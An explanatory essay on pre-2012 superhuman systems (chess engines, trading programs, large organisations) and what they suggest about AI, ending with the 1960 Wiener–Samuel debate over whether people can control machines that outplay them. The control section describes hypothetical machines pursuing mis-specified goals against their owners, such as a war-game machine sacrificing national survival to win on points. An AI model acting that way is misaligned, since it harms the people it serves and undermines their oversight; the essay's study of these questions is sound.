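# Superhuman systems before modern machine learning and what they teach about AI

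## What counts as a superhuman system, and which ones came before modern machine learning?

A system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than any individual human can. The best-known early machine example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the following decade, trading programs came to react to share prices faster than any person could. Large organisations such as companies and states are far older, and they do more work than one person could finish in a lifetime. All of these existed before about 2012, when the present kind of AI began to dominate the field.

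These older systems matter to the debate about AI because they provide the closest thing we have to a record of how people fare alongside superhuman systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match a typical person on most mental tasks.

Calling something superhuman is informative only if the claim names the task and the respect in which it beats humans: better results (quality), quicker results (speed) or more of them (volume). By the definition above, a pocket calculator and a group of ten therapists both qualify as superhuman. Computers passed every human at arithmetic long ago, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one therapist, an example from *Coordinated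 human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

### Optimisers, objectives and proxies

An optimiser is a system that searches among options for those that score highest on some objective. The objective is the quantity that people build or pay the system to increase, such as wins for a chess program, profit for a trading program or sales for a sales department. A chess program is literally an optimiser, since it scores what each possible move might lead to and plays the move with the best score. A pocket calculator is not, since it works out one answer without comparing alternatives. A company is harder to classify, because its managers compare plans but use different standards to do so. *Defining optimization*, a statement of the problem by researchers on the theory of agents, says that the field has no accepted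 formal definition and that people mostly feel they know an optimiser when they see one.

Many objectives are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people really want, and a proxy can rise while the real aim suffers. Suppose a clinic pays its doctors by the number of patients they see. Doctors can see more patients by organising their day better or by cutting every visit to four minutes. Better organisation can only add so many patients, so the harder the clinic pushes to raise the number, the more of the increase will come from short visits. Chess is unusual in having almost no gap between the objective and the real aim, because winning under the rules is exactly what the program's owner wants. The gap is considerably larger for profit and sales targets.

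Modern machine learning means training large neural networks on data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training gradually and automatically adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the data. The older systems mostly followed rules that people wrote. Programmers specified how to value a chess position or when to sell a share, and legislators and managers wrote the rules of organisations. In principle, someone could read those rules and change a line. This difference is the main reason for drawing a boundary around 2012, and it is also a reason to be careful when applying lessons from the older systems to modern ones.

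### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which an intelligence could exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence can do what a human does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects. It does best on tasks that split into parts that can be worked on simultaneously, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising the existing ones better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, records that Bostrom's definition requires such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind, but it need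 not be faster.

The guide compares this with baking, where one baker can beat another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It adds that the collective kind is a little out of place in the list, since forming a group seems to be a way to get faster or better results, not a separate sort of result. In a group, somebody has to divide the task, the members spend effort on communication, and the group cannot produce a single unit as quickly as one very fast worker could. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one would.

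Bostrom defined "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (reproduced in EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*). Today's companies, states and scientific communities are themselves current cognitive systems, so none of them meets this definition. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, accordingly calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence but does not call them collective superintelligences.

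Genewein and colleagues set a similar bar for superintelligence. They have in mind at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is roughly a whole research field or a large corporation. They also exclude systems that excel in only one domain, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. None of the older systems is a superintelligence on either account. Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence are still useful for sorting these systems' narrower advantages, although he meant them for minds of general ability.

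### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

A system can outperform everyone and still make mistakes. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes two stricter standards. They concern whether you could have spotted those mistakes beforehand, and both are relative to a particular observer and domain.

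A system is epistemically efficient if you can't predict the errors in its estimates. An estimate may be badly wrong, but you can't tell in which direction, so your best guess at the error is zero. Arbital gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number, but if you had good reason to expect it to overestimate by 10%, it would have access to the same reason and would already have corrected its estimate.

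The closest everyday example is the short-run price of a heavily traded stock. According to Arbital, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the share prices of the largest American companies over a single month is mistaken. These prices sometimes fall sharply, and afterwards it may seem obvious that they were too high. But if traders could reliably have foreseen the fall, they would have sold earlier and the price would have dropped then. Efficiency here is a property of the price, which many buyers and sellers produce together, and a single trader or trading program does not necessarily share it.

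A system is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its objective better than the one it picks. Formally, E[*U*(*s*\*)] ≥ E[*U*(*s*)] for every strategy *s* that you can think of within the domain, where *U* is the system's objective, E is the expected value and *s*\* is the strategy it picks. Arbital gives the example of a chess program judged by an ordinary player. If the program moves a pawn to a strange square, the player should infer that the move is stronger than it looks, or that the move they expected was surprisingly bad, rather than that the program has blundered or likes moving pawns.

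Arbital's entry, which dates from the mid-2010s, holds that the programs of that time were far ahead of any human player, but not so good that every apparent mistake had to be a good move. If an expert claimed to have found a better one, however, the claim could not be dismissed out of hand. Engines have since become much stronger, which leaves less room for such discoveries, but a player can still win every match while choosing some moves that an opponent could have improved.

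Markets have no equivalent of instrumental efficiency, because a price is an estimate and does not select among plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a well-traded market to get a nuclear reactor design and be confident that no engineer could have proposed a better one.

The concept of efficiency is useful for checking predictions about very capable systems. If a writer predicts that an AI will pursue a goal by one method, and a reader can see within five minutes that another method would serve the goal better, the prediction is probably bad. A critic in the comments under the Arbital entry replied that very few arguments about superintelligence need so strong a property, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. The critic seems right. A system with predictable weaknesses in some areas can do great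 harm or good in others, and the older systems are all of this kind.

### Chess engines, trading programs and large organisations

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves by searching ahead and scoring positions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the first comprehensive analysis of how a computer might do this. *Computers and chess masters*, a history of the machines' effect on elite play, contrasts Shannon's exhaustive, tree-like search with human players' focus on a few promising moves. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov two. Deep Blue does not fit neatly into any one of Bostrom's kinds. It was very fast, but it was not a speeded-up human mind, because no human plays by that method. Its speed let it search more positions and find better moves, so its opponent faced an advantage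 in quality. It could use this ability only to play chess.

Automated trading is buying and selling by programs that decide timing, price or quantity without a person approving each order. The programs also place the orders and then monitor them, as *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* describes. Their obvious advantage over people is reaction time, which lets them profit from arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive before the two prices meet. High-frequency trading is the extreme form and profits from reacting within thousandths of a second or less. A person with an hour to think might well judge any one of these trades correctly, but the opportunity is gone before a person can read the screen. *How Complexity and Uncertainty Grew with Algorithmic Trading* found that over about a decade, as such programs spread, price movements became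 more predictable at the coarse scale that analysts had used before, while new uncertainty appeared at finer scales. People still trade in these markets, and according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, an official report on a sudden price swing in US government debt in 2014 stressed how strongly human and algorithmic traders depended on one another.

A large organisation is a group of people whose roles, rules and pay direct them towards common tasks. Some of its advantage comes from having more people. AI Impacts adds that members can teach one another, specialise, and catch one another's wrong suggestions before the group acts on them. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example that the best airliner Boeing can design is very likely far superior to the best that any single Boeing engineer could design alone. In that case, suitably dividing a large amount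 of work improves the quality of the result. An organisation can also do nearly anything that people can do, including hiring, building, advertising, lobbying and going to court, but it acts through employees who have their own interests and sometimes refuse.

| System | Task | Kind of superiority | Range of possible actions | Humans among the working parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Choosing moves in a game of chess | Quality of play, which rests on fast search | The legal moves in a position, usually a few dozen | No |
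| Trading program | Placing and cancelling orders in response to prices | Speed | Buying, selling, waiting or cancelling, at some price and quantity | Not in the program, though people trade in the same market |
| Large organisation | Work that divides into many parts, such as designing an airliner | Volume, and through specialisation sometimes quality | Almost anything that people can do together | Yes, throughout |

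The last two columns probably matter most for comparisons with AI. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. Its range of actions can be closer to a company's than to a chess engine's, yet it needs no humans as working parts. None of the three older systems has that combination, so each resembles an AI agent only in part.

The boundary with modern machine learning isn't clean either. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned from play in the 1950s, and the leading chess engines later adopted neural networks. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the champion engine, after less than 24 hours of training, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) recounts.

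Writers on AI use the older systems to reassure, to warn, or to look for methods of control. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that corporations already act without love for human beings, yet mostly obey the law and do much good, so companies run by machines need not be very different. The strongest version of the warning, which Arbital reports but rejects, is that corporations are already superintelligences and are the real threat. AI Impacts proposes studying how people have restrained powerful institutions to learn whether any method keeps working as the institution becomes more capable.

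## How did machines come to play chess better than any human?

Chess programs overtook people by searching through possible moves and scoring the positions those moves led to. Programmers had the basic procedure by the end of the 1950s. Faster computers and better shortcuts made the programs stronger, and by about 2006 the best one had a higher rating than any human. The leading engines began using neural networks only later. In the strongest engines, the networks replaced the scoring method, but the search remained.

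### Search and evaluation

Every game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a program with unlimited time could list all possible games and work backwards from the results to find a perfect first move. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, Ensmenger (2011) puts the average game at 42 moves a side, with 38 legal choices at each turn. That gives 38⁸⁴ possible games, a 133-digit number and far too many for any computer to list. A practical program has to stop after a few turns and estimate which side is in the better position.

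The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. The simplest kind counts the pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Black's pieces count negatively, so a positive total favours White. Chess players had worked out most of these values before computers existed. Stronger programs add other features, such as the safety of the king and the freedom of the pieces to move, and multiply each by a weight:

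*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

Here *s* is the position, each φ is a feature that the programmers chose, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. The free engine Stockfish used this form in 2016, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

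The program then chooses a move by minimax, a rule that assumes White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. The program carries the scores back from the end of each line to the present position. Suppose it is White's turn, material is level, and the program looks one move ahead for each side. White can take an undefended pawn with a knight or a defended pawn with the queen.

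```
White to move, material level
├── Knight takes undefended pawn
│   ├── Black makes a quiet move          +1
│   └── Black takes a pawn elsewhere       0
└── Queen takes defended pawn
    ├── Black recaptures the queen        −8
    └── Black's other replies             not examined
```

Black's better reply to the knight's capture makes the material even, so that capture is worth 0, the lower of the two scores. The program then considers the queen's capture and immediately finds that Black can recapture, leaving White with a pawn for a queen, or 1 − 9 = −8. Black's remaining replies might make the queen's capture even worse for White, but they can't raise its score above −8, because Black can always choose to recapture. White already has a move worth 0, so the program skips those replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same choice as the full calculation.

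How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If the program had started with the queen's capture, it would have had to examine both replies to the knight's capture as well. For a search *d* turns deep with *b* moves at each turn, the full tree has about *b*ᵈ positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta needs only about *b* to the power *d*/2 (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007, *Checkers Is Solved*). With 38 moves and six turns, that is 55,000 positions instead of 3 billion. So a program with good move ordering can look up to twice as far ahead for the same effort.

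The small tree also shows the main weakness of the method. A program that stopped searching right after the queen took the pawn would count an extra pawn for White and miss the loss of the queen one turn later. Programmers call this the horizon effect. They reduce it with quiescence search, which continues any line that ends in the middle of an exchange until no captures or checks are pending. Quiescence search can't remove the problem, because a serious loss may always lie just beyond the last position examined.

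In a 1950 article, Shannon argued that programs should pick out a few promising moves and follow them deeply, as strong players do. He expected full-width search, which examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, to be slow and weak. But the article described only the full-width version in detail. That version was easy to program and hard to break, and it played better on faster machines. Ensmenger reports that researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach after a program that combined minimax with alpha-beta won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s.

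### Deep Blue and the 1997 match

Deep Blue took this method as far as the hardware of the 1990s allowed. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success to a chess search engine on a single chip, many such chips running in parallel, deeper search along selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The machine had 480 of these chips, 16 on each of its 30 processors. It searched 200 million positions a second, which according to Ensmenger let it look an average of six to eight moves ahead.

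Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth in 19 moves to win the match 3½ to 2½.

Deep Blue's match win is weaker evidence of superior play than its fame suggests. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore says the result doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. IBM dismantled the machine before it had played enough games to get a rating, so nobody could settle the question afterwards.

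### What an engine's rating means

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts 1 point and a draw half a point, and the system predicts a player's average score per game from the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the opponent's rating lead. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 100 points behind expects 0.36, and one who is 400 points behind expects 0.09.

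Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2882, in May 2014. The Computer Chess Index (2026) put Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines had, so 3600 is a reasonable estimate for a leading engine. Under the Elo formula, that 718-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 0.016 points per game. Carlsen at his best would score about 1.6 points in 100 games, the equivalent of three draws and 97 losses.

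That figure is less exact than it looks, since engine ratings come almost entirely from games between engines. One list from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, is based on 808,907 games by 562 programs. The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every program would not change the predictions for games between them, but it would greatly lower Carlsen's expected score against them. A list's starting level is partly a convention. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, shows Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for one variant of chess and at 3829 on a list for another. Even within the ordinary ratings, Carlsen's expected score in 100 games ranges from about 1.1 to 2.1 points depending on the engine's thinking time. The engine is still clearly stronger, and Stockfish's developers describe version 18 as stronger than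 any human even on old or low-end hardware.

### How long the crossing took

In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 MacHack Six became the first program to beat a human in official tournament play. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s, and Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. The prediction came true after about forty years.

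AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to a rating above any human's. A 1957 program was rated about 800, and in 2006 the engine Rybka reached 2902, passing Kasparov's peak of 2851, the highest rating any human had reached by then. The 2006 rating comes from the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, but the 1957 rating is less certain because AI Impacts took it from a diagram whose sources it couldn't find. Home computers covered the upper part of this range faster. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best of them was rated 1631 in 1984, and by 2005 a program on an ordinary processor had passed the top humans.

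The period of rough parity was short by comparison, about nine years from Deep Blue's match to Rybka's rating. This may be because the players the public considers great occupy only a narrow part of the wide range of human skill. The best programs gained about 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006. At that pace, a program would go from 2500, the minimum rating for a grandmaster, to Kasparov's level in eight years. Progress did not slow after programs passed that level. The top engine rating was 3558 in July 2020, a further gain of about 47 points a year, though ratings from different pools are hard to compare here too.

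Faster computers explain only part of this improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared an old version of Stockfish with a recent one, using varying amounts of computing time, and attributed 30–50% of the gain to computing power and the rest to better programs. Stockfish was also a far better player than Deep Blue, although it examined only 70 million positions a second in a 2017 test, about a third of Deep Blue's rate.

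### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Machines passed the best humans at checkers (draughts) slightly earlier than at chess, and researchers later found the result of perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989. Its great opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won a world championship match against Chinook in 1992, withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and died eight months later. By 1996 the program was much stronger than any living player, but it had never beaten Tinsley in a completed match. Schaeffer and colleagues say this left open which of the two was better. A program that provably never loses would answer that question another way.

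A proof published in 2007 showed that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Some programs worked backwards, starting with one piece on the board and adding pieces one at a time, to find the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until each line that mattered reached one of these positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof needed only around 10¹⁴ steps of forward search, because a proof that Black can't lose needs just one good answer to each of White's moves, and the same holds with the colours reversed.

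Chess engines play better than any human, but no one can yet guarantee them at least a draw against every opponent. The checkers program Chinook was superhuman by 1996, but its makers could make that guarantee only in 2007. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time.

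### AlphaZero and neural evaluation

Until 2017 every champion chess engine relied on scoring rules that people had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game. It replaced the hand-written scoring rules with a neural network that took in a position and gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

These outputs steered a different kind of search. AlphaZero explored one line at a time from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gave a high probability, moves that had led to good positions so far, and moves it had rarely tried. After many such lines it had a new set of move probabilities, **π**, usually better than the network's first guess because they took account of what the search had found. The program played both sides of each game in this way. Training then adjusted the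 network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the gap between the predicted result and the actual result *z*. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guided the next games, which produced better data for further training.

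AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training, though Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. By the Elo formula, that score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a rating lead of about 100 points. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match doesn't cleanly compare their methods. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions, 80,000 a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which made it much closer to the selective player that Shannon had wanted in 1950.

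Stockfish's developers adopted learned scoring but kept their own search. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that runs fast enough on an ordinary processor because only part of it has to be recalculated after each move. The new version was about 93 Elo points stronger than the old one in a test of 60,000 games, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Three years later the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, which was by then some 250 points weaker, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The search is still alpha-beta, which programmers can read and change, but the program now evaluates positions using numbers produced by training instead of a formula written by experts.

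Stockfish still leads in 2026, though by less than its titles suggest. It won the January–April season of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 59 points to 41, its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Its opponent, Reckless, is a newcomer that displaced the usual finalist, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. In the lists for chess variants that Banks published in September, Reckless and Stockfish 18 were within the margin of error of each other, and an engine called Torch was close behind. Stockfish 19, which testers had just begun to rate that month, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. The two traditions have also merged, as the Stockfish team trains its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

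### Chess as a yardstick for intelligence

Early AI researchers expected much more from a champion chess machine than good chess. Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger's history cites the remark from 1973, but his lecture slides, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011), date it to 1958. The reasoning was that people need intelligence to play chess well, so a machine that played well would have to have whatever intelligence consists of.

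Deep Blue showed that there are at least two ways to play chess well. Studies of human players found that they rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely mostly on recognising patterns, whereas Deep Blue relied far more on calculation than on pattern recognition. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that chess required thought, but after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in 1996 he concluded that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

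Simon has a partial defence. He and Newell had written in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thinking. If they meant that a successful chess machine had to play as people do, Deep Blue wasn't one. But then winning matches could never have been the test, even though the field went on to measure that.

Researchers long called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap, simple and quick to reproduce. The phrase goes back to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who used it in 1965 to justify spending expensive computer time on chess. In 1997 John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. They would have learned something,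 but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

According to Ensmenger, chess had prestige, a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, a rating system and regular tournaments, so researchers could show measurable progress every year when most of AI could not. Their minimax programs also played better with each faster computer. Competitions then shifted researchers' effort from studying how people or machines think to beating opponents, and Ensmenger judges that the field produced few theoretical insights.

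This verdict seems right about the route to Deep Blue, but too harsh on game research as a whole. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that programmers have successfully used powerful search techniques in planning, optimisation and the analysis of biological data. Ensmenger also wrote in 2011 that computer chess had not been followed by another success, and that the best programs for the board game Go played no better than advanced amateurs. Within about six years, DeepMind's programs had surpassed the best humans at Go, and the same learning method had produced a new chess champion.

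Success at chess was a poor guide to when machines would master other tasks, even other board games. Programs like Deep Blue needed about another twenty years to beat the champions of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. They failed entirely at Go because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, no one found a workable formula for scoring an unfinished position. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play in that game, reaching superhuman play in 2017, two decades after Kasparov's defeat. By contrast, programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising the contents of photographs, according to AI Impacts (2020), although that is a smaller improvement than from beginner to champion.

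Deep Blue's method carried over to tasks that had exact rules and for which people could write a formula to judge an unfinished game. Checkers and chess met both requirements, but Go met only the first. AlphaZero did not need a handwritten formula, and the same algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go, though DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. It still needed a task that a program could simulate perfectly, practise millions of times and score without dispute at the end. In 1997, the best clue to what machines would master next was whether anyone could write down how to score a half-finished task, which was a much better guide than how much intelligence the task demanded of people.

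## Can people control a machine that outplays them?

In 1960 two computing pioneers argued over this question in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), pointed to a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied that Wiener had misunderstood what such a machine is. Each was partly right, and much of their disagreement was over the meaning of "control". Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves or count on beating it, but he could still stop it, rewrite it and decide what it was for. People have since been in the same position with chess engines.

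### A program that beat its author

Samuel's program looked ahead and scored positions, as later chess engines did. Its novelty was that the scoring improved with experience. Samuel (1959) used two methods. In rote learning, the program stored about 53,000 positions it had encountered, with the scores its search had produced. When a later search reached one of them, the stored score already took account of several further moves, so the program in effect searched further ahead. The other method played two versions of the program against each other. Version A adjusted its weights after every move, while version B kept its weights fixed during each game. If A won, B took over A's weights, and if A lost, the program made an arbitrary change to A's weights and tried again.

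A small change in weights can produce a different style of play. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963, Wiener imagines a program that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, and whose past games might shift the ratio to 10:3:2. Suppose it has to choose between a move that wins one piece and adds two units of mobility, and a move that adds one unit of command. Under the old weights, these moves score 12 and 9, so the program takes the piece. Under the new weights, they score 8 and 10, so it plays for command. This preference came from the results of past games, not directly from the programmer, who chose which features to count and how to adjust the weights.

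After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program was markedly better than Samuel, who was not a checkers expert. Wiener records that the program won fairly consistently for a considerable period, until Samuel took some instruction, practised, and began to win again.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that programs like the checkers player "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. The program's tactics and the weights it arrived at surprised the people who played it. This seemed to refute the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain subject to its makers. Wiener described two ways in which this incomplete control could do harm.

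One problem is that people may understand a machine too late to control it. Wiener accepted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they may need far longer than the machine needs to finish its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. An off switch is likewise of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are.

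The other problem is that a machine pursues the purpose as its owner stated it, which may differ from what the owner wants. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to direct a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. Wiener took the pattern from old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

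The bottle factory goes wrong only if its purpose is badly specified and its owner fails to check on it. Weekly inspections of the warehouse make a bad specification much less dangerous, because the owner would notice the bottles piling up. Inspections can be less frequent if the purpose is well specified. Wiener attached the same condition to his best-known warning: if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really desire. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, credits Wiener with tracing the danger of advanced AI to the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose, although its short summary leaves out the condition about interference.

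### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote, in the central sentence reproduced in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He reasoned, in a longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The machine, he wrote, can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

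Samuel held this view for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and had not lived to see that these fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel also wrote that automatic factories had arrived more slowly than Wiener forecast, because even menial factory jobs depended on vision, which was hard to duplicate, but that computers had advanced much faster than forecast at handling information.

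Surprisingly, Samuel quoted Wiener with approval in the same comments. Wiener had written in 1952 that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel called this conclusion still valid. The bottle factory, for example, has no will of its own and ruins its owner by carrying out a stupid instruction very efficiently.

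### How strong the program really was

Both sides of the dispute assumed that Samuel's program was impressive, but its reputation soon far exceeded its playing strength. Good amateurs found the 1959 program "tricky but beatable". Yet *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) quotes Wiener describing checkers programs as already better than a master up to the end game. The public's evidence came mainly from one game in 1962, in which the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players.

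Jonathan Schaeffer of the Chinook team later reanalyzed the game, as described in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey was not a former champion in 1962, as he won the state title only in 1966. Chinook's analysis shows that the game was level until Nealey's 16th move, which took the last guard off the back row and gave the program a king for nothing. The program's 25th move, which Samuel's notes describe as a masterstroke that made the win certain, was a serious blunder. Nealey could have drawn but missed the right reply.

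The program did worse afterwards. Nealey won one game and drew five in a six-game rematch played by postcard over more than five months. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were competing for the world championship, and lost all eight. Yet the belief that computers had mastered checkers persisted. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding council had rejected a proposal for research on the game, an official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

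So the program was not superhuman in 1960 or 1966. It was better than one mediocre player, for a while, at a game in which it could do no damage. This weakens Wiener's example but not really his argument, which requires only a machine that does things its maker didn't foresee. Samuel's program did such things, because, as Wiener pointed out, Samuel should have had no difficulty beating it if he had foreseen all its habits.

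Samuel's slogan is true in the sense that the program's behaviour follows from its code and the games it has played, but the programmer did not have that behaviour in mind. Other researchers of the period were counting on machines to do things their programmers had not thought of. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, finds that they often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for "originality". Samuel also concedes most of Wiener's argument when he writes of "subsidiary intentions". Filling the warehouse with bottles is a subsidiary intention, since it is derived from the programmer's goal by the programmer's rules, but the result is still a disaster.

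Samuel was right that the machine had no will and posed no threat to anyone. Wiener had confused losing to it at checkers with losing control of it. Samuel could have switched off the computer even if it beat him in every game.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable result

People can predict what a machine's actions will lead to even when they can't predict the actions themselves. Suppose an expert can guess a chess engine's next move half the time. If the guesses are independent, the expert's chance of predicting all its moves in a 40-move game is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Yet going by the ratings, the same expert can be about 97% sure that a leading engine will beat Magnus Carlsen.

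The two predictions are compatible because the result is a sum over all the ways the game might go:

P(engine wins) = Σ P(*g*), summed over every possible game *g* that ends in a win for the engine

Any particular sequence of moves is very unlikely, but the engine will almost certainly win. An observer needs to know only the engine's goal and its strength relative to the opponent's to predict the result, but would have to play as well as the engine to predict every move. As a metaphor for the extreme case, Arbital suggests imagining a machine that maximises paperclips as a time machine that always produces whatever output leads to the most paperclips. Real engines make mistakes, so the metaphor overstates their ability, but it rightly focuses the observer on the objective.

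Someone can be confident that a chess engine will win and still have almost no idea how many pawns will be left or how long the game will last. This limit is easy to overlook in chess because the engine's owner cares only about the result. With the bottle factory, an observer could have predicted high output with equal confidence, and the owner would still have gone bankrupt. Wiener was worried about "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which a forecast of success at the game doesn't cover.

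### Why chess engines stayed under control

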